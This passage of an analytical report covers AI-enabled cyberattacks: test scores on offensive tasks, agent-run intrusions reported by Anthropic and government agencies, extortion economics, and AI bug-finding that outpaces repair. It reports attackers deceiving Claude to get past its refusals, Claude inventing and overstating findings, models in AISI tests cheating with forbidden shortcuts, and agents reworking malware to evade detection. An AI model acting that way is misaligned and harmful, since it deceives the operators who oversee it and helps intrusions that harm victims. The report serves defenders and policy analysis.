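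### Staying unnoticed and keeping an attack together

The clearest public comparison of separate skills is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the company that supplied DeepMind's challenges in 2025. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tests cover a single skill, while others require a long operation or an attack on real, up-to-date software and hardware.

| What Irregular tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
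|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Real products with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Evasion hardly improved, while everything else did. If an attack required one task each in attacking networks, exploiting flaws and evading detection, with independent chances of success, the older model would succeed 41% of the time and the newer one 52%. The newer model already succeeds at 100% of the network and exploitation tasks, so only better evasion could raise its figure. If the attack had to evade detection twice, the newer model's chance would fall to 27%.

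This is the reverse of DeepMind's ranking, in which operational security had the best score and exploitation the worst. The two sets of challenges are different, so the reversal doesn't show that evasion has become harder. More likely, exploitation was never as far beyond models' abilities as one success in 16 suggested, and models have improved quickly at problems with a clear right answer. An agent can usually tell when it has broken into a machine, but it may get no signal when a monitoring system has detected it.

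Irregular's figure for evasion is also based on few tasks. The test had only 22 single tasks in total, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded every time in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been about evasion. The evasion average of 52% therefore includes those two tasks as well as any that it solved only sometimes.

A second difficulty appears in long scenarios, which require the agent to plan, adapt and recover from problems midway. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on single attacks against simulated networks but completed the long scenarios only 59% of the time. It succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 long scenarios, so the problem was mostly reliability.

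Poor judgement might explain some of the failures. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that ten experts at XBOW, which makes automated hacking tools for defenders, tested Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. They found the model outstanding at spotting flaws in code, but only fair at threat modelling (working out which dangers matter for a given system) and mediocre on command safety, where they described its answers as "technically right, practically wrong". Newer models may have better judgement.

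In tests against real products, the newer model solved more than twice as many challenges as the older one, but neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". Irregular's specialists had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Their predictions were imperfect, as GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

### People with AI, and agents against professionals

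Agents tested on cyber ranges work alone, but most offenders could supervise an agent and take over when it gets stuck. Early studies of people working with AI found little effect. *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan et al., 2024) had 62 Meta employees attempt a simulated attack with and without help from Llama 3, Meta's model at the time. About half had experience in offensive security. The help made no statistically significant difference for either group.

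By November 2026 the result was very different. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people with an AI coding agent did far better than those without one, even at getting into the internal network, the stage that AISI's early ranges skip. The two experiments used different tasks, and the earlier one gave people a chatbot, while the later one gave them an agent that could act for them. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting the AI do the work itself.

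*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) describes the most realistic comparison between agents and professionals, which took place on a live university network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers recruited ten professional testers and ran six existing AI agents and their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, many of which can work at once, and a separate component checks their findings.

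ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional tester. The existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, which supports Booz Allen's view that the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

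The agents were good at searching a large network systematically and following up several leads at the same time, whereas a person has to choose one. They were worse than people at telling real flaws from false alarms, and they struggled with programs that can only be operated through a graphical interface. These findings are about 2025 models and may be out of date, especially the one about graphical interfaces.

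The study shows that an agent could find weaknesses among thousands of ordinary machines on a real network, with all their clutter and odd configurations, for less than it costs to hire a professional. But the university's IT staff knew about the study and let through actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so it can't show how far an uninvited agent would have got before somebody cut it off.

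### From test scores to estimates of harm

None of these tests measures harm. Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, tried to bridge the gap in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). They built nine models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method, and divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. In outline, every model multiplies four quantities:

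expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step. The group then asked how an AI with a given score on two benchmarks would change each quantity. One benchmark was made of CTF puzzles, and the other was based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Human experts made estimates, saw one another's reasoning and revised their estimates. Language models acting as experts supplied more estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible harm for each model.

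The results suggested faster and more effective attacks on more targets, but the main cause differed from model to model. AI might mostly bring in new offenders for one kind of attack and mostly raise the chance of success for another. This difference matters to defenders because blocking beginners requires different measures from slowing down an experienced gang.

Because such models multiply four quantities, modest changes in each can greatly change the result. If AI raised each quantity by half, expected harm would rise about fivefold. Errors compound in the same way. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be up to 16 times too high or too low. The spread of results reflects only the part of this uncertainty that the experts recognised when they gave their ranges.

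The link between benchmarks and individual steps is even weaker. A score on CTF puzzles is reasonable evidence about exploiting a flaw, but estimates for steps such as getting a victim to pay a ransom depend almost entirely on the experts' general knowledge. Models like these are most useful when experts use them to state, step by step, what they think AI changes, because a later study can then check the step that matters most to the total.

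### When a model passes the test

A model can get a perfect score because the test has become too easy. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39%. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. Older flaws have often been discussed in public, which might help a model that learned from those discussions, and newer software may be better protected. Either way, the 100% score is weak evidence of how the model would do against a fully updated system.

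Cheating can also distort a test score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one set of AISI's tests tried shortcuts or forbidden actions to find the hidden text. The score exaggerates a model's skill if the shortcut exists only because of how the testers built the puzzle, but a shortcut that would also work in a real network shows a skill that worries defenders, since intruders don't follow rules either.

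Even good tests leave room for dispute about what a model has achieved. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said that Zero Energy supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, because a company network that follows much of the standard advice is still far less secure than the most secure systems. Most companies are closer to that network's level of security, and many are less secure than it is.

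For those companies, the tests support a fairly firm conclusion that moving through an ordinary network and taking it over no longer takes rare skill, at least for somebody who can use one of the best models without its safeguards. Defenders should no longer rely on that work being difficult. Of the technical steps, evading detection is the most likely to still be hard, but that difficulty protects only organisations with someone to notice an alarm and act on it, which a small firm may not have.

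In November 2026 the head of the National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, because AI makes it much easier to find and use flaws that organisations have long tolerated. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not so far seen exploitation of flaws grow as fast as their discovery. One reason may be that offenders are slow to adopt the strongest models, or cannot get them without safeguards. Some ransomware gangs may also have already been breaking into as many companies as they had the staff to extort.

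## What people still did in intrusions run largely by AI

Reports of real intrusions give some idea of what attackers still need people for. The most detailed public reports come from Anthropic, which can see what attackers ask its models to do. Since the autumn of 2026, government agencies that deal with the victims have added their own.

### Thirty targets and a few minutes of review

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

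The group had built software that divided an attack into technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Most of Claude's tools were ordinary open-source security programs. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved on to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on part of the operation.

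People chose the targets. They also had to deceive Claude about what it was doing, because it is trained to refuse such work. After that, they mainly approved escalations: moving from reconnaissance to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take.

| Part of the intrusion | Claude's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in through it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
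| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the shortest reviews were paired with the shortest runs and the longest with the longest, people's reviews took only 3 to 5% of the time. One reviewer working without a break could have kept up with about 18 to 30 runs at once. Dropping the reviews would have made these two stages only 3 to 6% faster.

That is well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people in the whole campaign. The rest of the human effort presumably went into tasks such as choosing targets and checking results. Even 10 to 20% may be too low. Anthropic inferred the split from the pace and volume of activity on its own service, so it couldn't see how long people spent discussing targets or writing software elsewhere. It also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions achieved their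 aims, and the estimate doesn't include those teams' work.

The operators had to check everything Claude claimed, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, a commentary from a technology research firm, agrees that the campaign wasn't fully autonomous and notes that, ironically, attackers may now have the same trouble trusting AI as defenders do.

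Most of the 30 targets seem to have kept the group out, even though it had plenty of cheap AI labour and needed only minutes of human review. The difficulty of breaking in therefore probably limited the group more than the need for human approval did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic was banning the group's accounts as it found them, which may have cut some attempts short.

### Spies, extortionists and a lone activist

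Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a broader set of cases, covering activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent typical misuse.

One was an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular focus on military drones. The operation used AI to research targets, run phishing campaigns and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products began to recognise its malware, AI agents reworked it. A person still made each targeting decision but otherwise mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

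The automatic reworking matters because evasion was the weakest technical skill in Irregular's tests. In this case, agents had taken over one part of evasion, which was keeping known malware off the lists that security products check. A security team that watches for odd behaviour inside a network may still notice such an agent. Anthropic says only that "in theory" capable attackers could now get past these security products faster than defenders can update them.

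A second set of cases involved data extortion, in which criminals steal data and threaten to publish it unless they are paid. Anthropic suspects that the operators were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for this crime. One of them went from a single stolen access key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The operators often gave the agents a general goal and didn't understand the networks they were stealing from. They still had to make money from the data, and in one case they posted stolen material on a public website to pressure a technology provider to pay.

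In the third case, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The month-long campaign used AI access stolen from paying customers. The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with data from older breaches and built a service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. According to Anthropic, one person created the entire service.

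Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including at least two undergraduates, whose agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away. The operators mostly developed the system, read what it produced, and took part once there was a way into a network.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. The evidence about labour is strong. One person ran a campaign against 42 organisations and processed tens of millions of records, which would once have taken a team.

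These cases are good evidence of higher throughput but weaker evidence of new capability, because nobody observed the same offenders working without AI. Yu and colleagues did make that comparison with their paired testers. The Russian operators were probably capable already, and some of the extortionists may have been too. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI closing the gap in ability, but doesn't establish what that person could do before using AI.

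According to Anthropic, people have kept the decisions that matter most to them, such as choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents found. Anthropic also says that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. In its view, autonomy mainly cuts attackers' costs without much changing what they could gain.

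The offenders in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic attributes this to the extra safeguards on those two. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what these offenders could do with the kind of model that took over AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of its strongest models.

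### Government agencies see more attacks on old weaknesses

In November 2026, agencies in several countries began to describe similar attacks from the victims' side. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion. Security professionals had designed such software to test their own defences.

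The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC thought the agents were faster and more persistent than people and cost little to run. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, which fits the test results on evasion, but it warned that later frameworks might be quieter.

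People sometimes took over after agents had broken in. Attackers used their footholds for more agent-driven activity or, in some cases, for human activity inside the network, according to a post quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a newsletter by the NCSC's chief technology officer (Whitehouse, 2026). An attacker can thus use agents for the high-volume work of finding a way in and assign people only to the few victims worth their attention.

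The same week, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded (The Hacker News: *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Three of the five targets were critical infrastructure operators, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. The attackers got into two of these three without causing major disruption. The Swiss agency did not know who the attackers were.

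The success rate of four in five can't be applied to other attacks, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The count also changed within days. In its first notice, the agency said the agents had succeeded in every case known by then, and The Hacker News found no explanation for the difference. The Swiss cases do show that agent-driven attacks have reached smaller firms as well as infrastructure operators.

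The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. Like the NCSC, CISA found that the frameworks increased the speed and scale of attacks but didn't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploited.

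The FBI made a stronger claim than the NCSC about how far AI lowers the skill attackers need. According to the bureau's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), one such framework let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Some intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access, meaning control over protected parts of a system, in under three hours. The two agencies' findings are compatible, since a tool that gives a typical attacker nothing new may still help a beginner.

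### Approval as a choice

GTG-1002's operators approved each escalation, but other attackers have let agents proceed without such approval. The Hacker News reports that Italy's incident response team saw agents, running in parallel and without human input, break into a large number of systems within a few hours. In another campaign, one attacker used hundreds of agents to attack servers that manage office printers. The agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and reached 395 in 48 countries in all (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Nobody can review a break-in every two or three seconds, so any approval must have covered the campaign as a whole.

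Human approval was therefore mostly a choice. A mistake can do far more harm to a spy agency than to someone attacking every vulnerable print server on the internet, so a few minutes of review are worthwhile for the agency. This explanation fits the cases, but the groups' actual reasons are unknown.

Checking results was harder to skip, at least in 2025, because an operator who believed results Claude had made up would have wasted time or tried passwords that didn't work. By 2026, some offenders in Anthropic's second report had handed part of the checking to AI as well. So people may have less of this work to do as models improve, but it is hard to say how much is left because the published cases don't measure it.

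The choice of targets, by contrast, depends on what the attacker wants. The espionage groups and the hacktivist wanted particular victims, and each pursued a few dozen organisations. The print-server attacker would take anyone with the right weakness and reached hundreds. These counts are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that attackers who want particular victims are limited more by the supply of interesting targets than by labour. A person willing to attack anyone vulnerable can choose thousands of victims in one decision.

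### Getting victims to pay

An extortion gang that breaks into more companies earns more only if enough of them pay. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report from Coveware, which helps ransomware victims, found that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The share of victims who paid rose slightly from the previous quarter but stayed close to its historic low.

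Another security company, GuidePoint, counted 2,760 victims named on ransomware gangs' websites in the same quarter, a record and 75% more than a year earlier. Hinton reports that the share of GuidePoint's own clients who paid meanwhile fell from 50% to just under 21%, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That means nine payments in 18 cases in the earlier quarter and six in 29 cases in the later one, so total payments fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million. With so few cases, these changes could easily be due to chance, and GuidePoint says that its cases are more severe than most.

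The record number of victims is also an unreliable measure of how many attacks took place. Gangs publish the names, the victims haven't confirmed them, and gangs often remove those who pay. The lists therefore grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If gangs listed exactly the victims who refused, and all victims behaved like GuidePoint's clients, the fall in the share who paid from 50% to 21% would lengthen the lists by 58% with no increase in attacks. Victims' behavior probably didn't change that much in a year, so attacks very likely did increase, but by less than 75%.

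The Clop gang has repeatedly used a flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. Its history shows how attacking more organisations can raise a gang's income while victims' refusals to pay lower it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid each time, based on the cases Coveware handled. The last column of the table shows the product of Coveware's estimates.

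| Clop campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid | Implied number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | more than 100 | nearly 25% | about 25 |
| March 2023 | 100–150 | nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| Mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |

In mid-2023 Clop may have had more paying victims than ever, because the campaign's size made up for a much lower payment rate. A year later, size no longer made up for the low rate. A 2025 campaign took more sensitive data, which victims found hard to identify, but it also did badly. The problem of collecting from thousands of victims who won't pay therefore predates mass campaigns run by AI agents.

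Victims have good reasons to refuse to pay. They can't verify that the gang has deleted the data, and paying doesn't remove their duty to notify regulators and customers. In 2026, leaked internal messages from the extortion gang Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. Using an AI agent to steal data faster doesn't make a gang's promises of deletion or secrecy more believable.

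Whether victims refuse to pay still depends on what the gang has stolen. Hinton reports that payments traced to ShinyHunters, the collective behind Anthropic's extortion cases, averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Clop had named about 71 victims of its latest campaign by late September, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Clop had mostly taken engineering files, whereas regulators put more pressure on companies that lose customers' personal data. For some gangs, then, data that a victim will pay to keep private is probably scarcer than access to victims.

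A low payment rate also doesn't limit the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on a small company takes $2,000 of skilled labour and that one company in a hundred pays $50,000. The average attack earns $500, which is less than it costs. If agents cut the cost to $50, the average profit is $450, even though victims are no more willing to pay. This calculation omits the work of bargaining with victims, which could use up part of the saving. But it explains why GuidePoint advises insurers to stop assuming that the effort of an attack protects small companies, and why Anthropic expects attackers to go after victims who weren't worth the trouble before.

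The evidence indicates that victims' refusal to pay limits what extortion gangs earn, probably more so now that breaking in is cheap. These refusals have not visibly stopped the number of attacks from growing.

### Attacks that don't depend on payment

Some intrusions do harm without anyone paying. In October 2026, attackers used an AI framework against the European Commission. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission's payroll, leave and medical reimbursement systems were disrupted for more than ten days. The Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff broadly. It had taken several services offline as a precaution, so its defence caused part of the disruption, and the attackers could disrupt its work without completing their project.

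The hacktivist in Anthropic's report also didn't need a buyer or a willing victim, because the aim was to publish the names. Hardly any difficult steps remained after the break-in, since software did most of the work of making the stolen records searchable by strangers.

Spies have to turn stolen files into decisions, which used to require many analysts. GTG-1002 had Claude sort its stolen files by intelligence value, and the Russian operation spent several days analyzing the design of a drone's vision system. AI has taken over some of the reading, but somebody in a ministry or an army still has to believe the result and act on it. No public source shows how often that happens. This could plausibly be the new bottleneck in espionage, but that is a guess.

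### How far to trust the reports

Much of this account depends on companies describing misuse of their own products. Outsiders had little evidence to check Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002 against, because the company named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their records. Forrester wished the company had mapped the attack to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which would have made it easier to compare with other attacks.

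Anthropic's reporting improved in 2026, when it published technical traces for several of the cases and pointed out that Microsoft had described one of the Russian operation's methods in its own report in July. Other companies can use such traces to confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of the work AI did, because only Anthropic can read the conversations that would show this.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest. An account of Claude doing most of a spy team's work is alarming, but it also advertises Claude's abilities, and the 2025 report closes by urging security teams to use AI for defence. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defenders, and says it publishes cases to help others protect themselves. Its openness about Claude's invented results counts in its favour, since a pure sales pitch would have left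 them out. But the company still decides which cases to publish and how to describe them.

Forrester considers the publication valuable despite its gaps, because only AI companies can see enough of how attackers use their models. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on AI security. But it is right about visibility, so discounting company reports altogether would leave almost no evidence about how people and AI divide the work.

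However, each company sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025 but still thought the GTG-1002 case probably reflected how attackers used other leading models. It gave no data from those models. This gap has since become more important, because the NCSC found that attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no AI company has a record of it. Even when an attacker uses Claude for part of an intrusion, Anthropic may mistake another model's work for a person's, or not see it at all.

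Government agencies' agreement on the broad pattern is valuable because they have no model to sell, but they disclose even less about individual cases. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a shift towards "largely automated" attacks. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The bureau did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

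Several independent observers support the finding that agents now carry out much of an intrusion, quickly and mostly through old weaknesses. The figure of 80 to 90% comes only from Anthropic and describes a single campaign in 2025. A better measure would need the attackers' own records, including the hours they worked without AI and their failed attempts.

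## Finding software flaws and fixing them

Most of the agent-run intrusions that government agencies described in late 2026 relied on old weaknesses. An attacker may need a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet, to get into an organisation that installs updates promptly. The attacker would also need an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do harm. Few attackers could get these before AI. Models now make flaws much easier to find. Defenders use the same models, so many of them know of more flaws than they can fix.

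### Why working exploits were scarce

Anyone looking for a zero-day has to read or test a lot of code without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw. Many bugs only crash the program, and others are in code that an attacker can't reach, so an expert could spend weeks on a promising bug and end up with nothing. Security teams automated part of the search years ago with fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of random inputs to a program to see what breaks. By early 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.6 could instead read code and reason about it much as a human researcher would.

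Attackers also risk losing a zero-day whenever they use it. If a defender notices the attack and the software's maker fixes the flaw, the exploit stops working against everyone who installs the fix. The Golden Gate Institute points out that this makes attackers reluctant to use zero-days, which are expensive. A group with a single zero-day will probably save it for an important target, while a group that expects to find another next month can risk one on a lesser target. If zero-days become easier to find, even groups that already had some could therefore use them more often.

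### More than a dozen possible zero-days in a month

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that shortages of working exploits and of skilled people to use them had historically limited cyber operations. Its main evidence that AI is easing the shortage of exploits is a Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept looking for flaws while the operators were away. The group's research on network appliances (dedicated devices such as firewalls) produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month".

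Anthropic calls these findings "possible" and doesn't say how many were real, new and usable. The group's firmer results include several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which it confirmed in its own lab, and working exploits for several families of appliances. It also tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries, but Anthropic doesn't link any particular theft to a new exploit.

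The French-speaking hacktivist in the same report got further with fewer people. With Claude's help, this one person developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in website software and used it successfully against at least four sites.

Defenders' results also show how quickly the models have improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time.

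### Early access for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let companies that make important software search it for flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after the first weeks that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to the next model and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

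Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the partners' flaws have been fixed, because companies usually repair their own products quietly. The public figures cover Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects, where it reports flaws to the often unpaid maintainers of the code. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list. The later figures come from the November version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

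| Open-source flaws found by Claude | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and fixed about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. They won't have to fix all of it, since some reports are wrong and others describe bugs that hardly matter.

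VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker count of 217 fixed flaws on 2 November, only 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to criticize a rival source, but it's right that discovery is far ahead of repair.

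The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Once the details of a finding are public, outsiders can check them against its fingerprint.

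### Checking the reports

A maintainer who receives a report first has to check whether the flaw is real. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives an estimate that a popular open-source project had two or three reports a week to review before AI agents. By March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about what their AI had found.

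Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its findings before reporting them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That rate covers only the reviewed findings, and it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Some confirmed flaws are also still unreported for lack of capacity.

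Projects can now skip the wait for human review by joining the service described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), which sends them reports straight from the model and leaves the checking to their maintainers. VulnCheck examined 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19, accepted six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine, so they had turned down about three-quarters of those they had assessed. One project is too small a sample to establish an error rate for the service, and curl may have few serious flaws left to find. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, citing an "avalanche" of them.

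It is also uncertain how many of the Chinese-speaking group's dozen findings are real. About eleven would be if they held up as well as the findings that Anthropic's reviewers checked, but only about three if they held up as badly as the reports to curl. Even three would be a lot for a small team in one month. The group also needs only one that works, while a maintainer has to deal with every report.

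Duplicates add to the work. VulnCheck noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase shows that Claude often reported the same bug twice. VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. That may be happening too, but the increase isn't evidence of it.

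Careful checking can greatly reduce the load on maintainers. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Writing and testing a fix

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had patched, out of 530 serious ones reported. The programme was six weeks old, so the average couldn't include repairs that take longer than that, and the true figure is probably much higher. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

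AI can both find a flaw and write a patch for it, but the consultancy Luta Security argues that people still have to review the testing to make sure the patch doesn't break something else or stop the program from working with other software. One input that makes the program misbehave is enough to demonstrate a flaw, but whoever writes the patch has to keep everything else working, including uses the maintainers may never have heard of.

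How quickly flaws are fixed also depends on who owns the code. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies repairing their own software, without having to go through volunteers. Sending a proposed fix with the report may also help. The security company Trail of Bits, which proposes fixes for some of its findings, had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases by August 2026. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of these, or 23%, and proposed fixes for another 213 were waiting for them. That 23% is about twice Anthropic's share in November, although the two programmes cover different projects and may count bugs differently.

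### Getting the fix onto every machine

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is released, whether or not anybody has installed it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to find out where it runs, test the new version and schedule the update. They have many flaws to deal with. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 entries published that year in CVE, the main public catalogue of flaws, or about 300 a day. An earlier projection, reported by Forkast, was a little over 60,000 for the whole year.

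Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on a July survey of more than 80 senior American security leaders. In the survey, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they rely on was detecting more flaws than they could fix, and only 11% planned to invest next in more detection.

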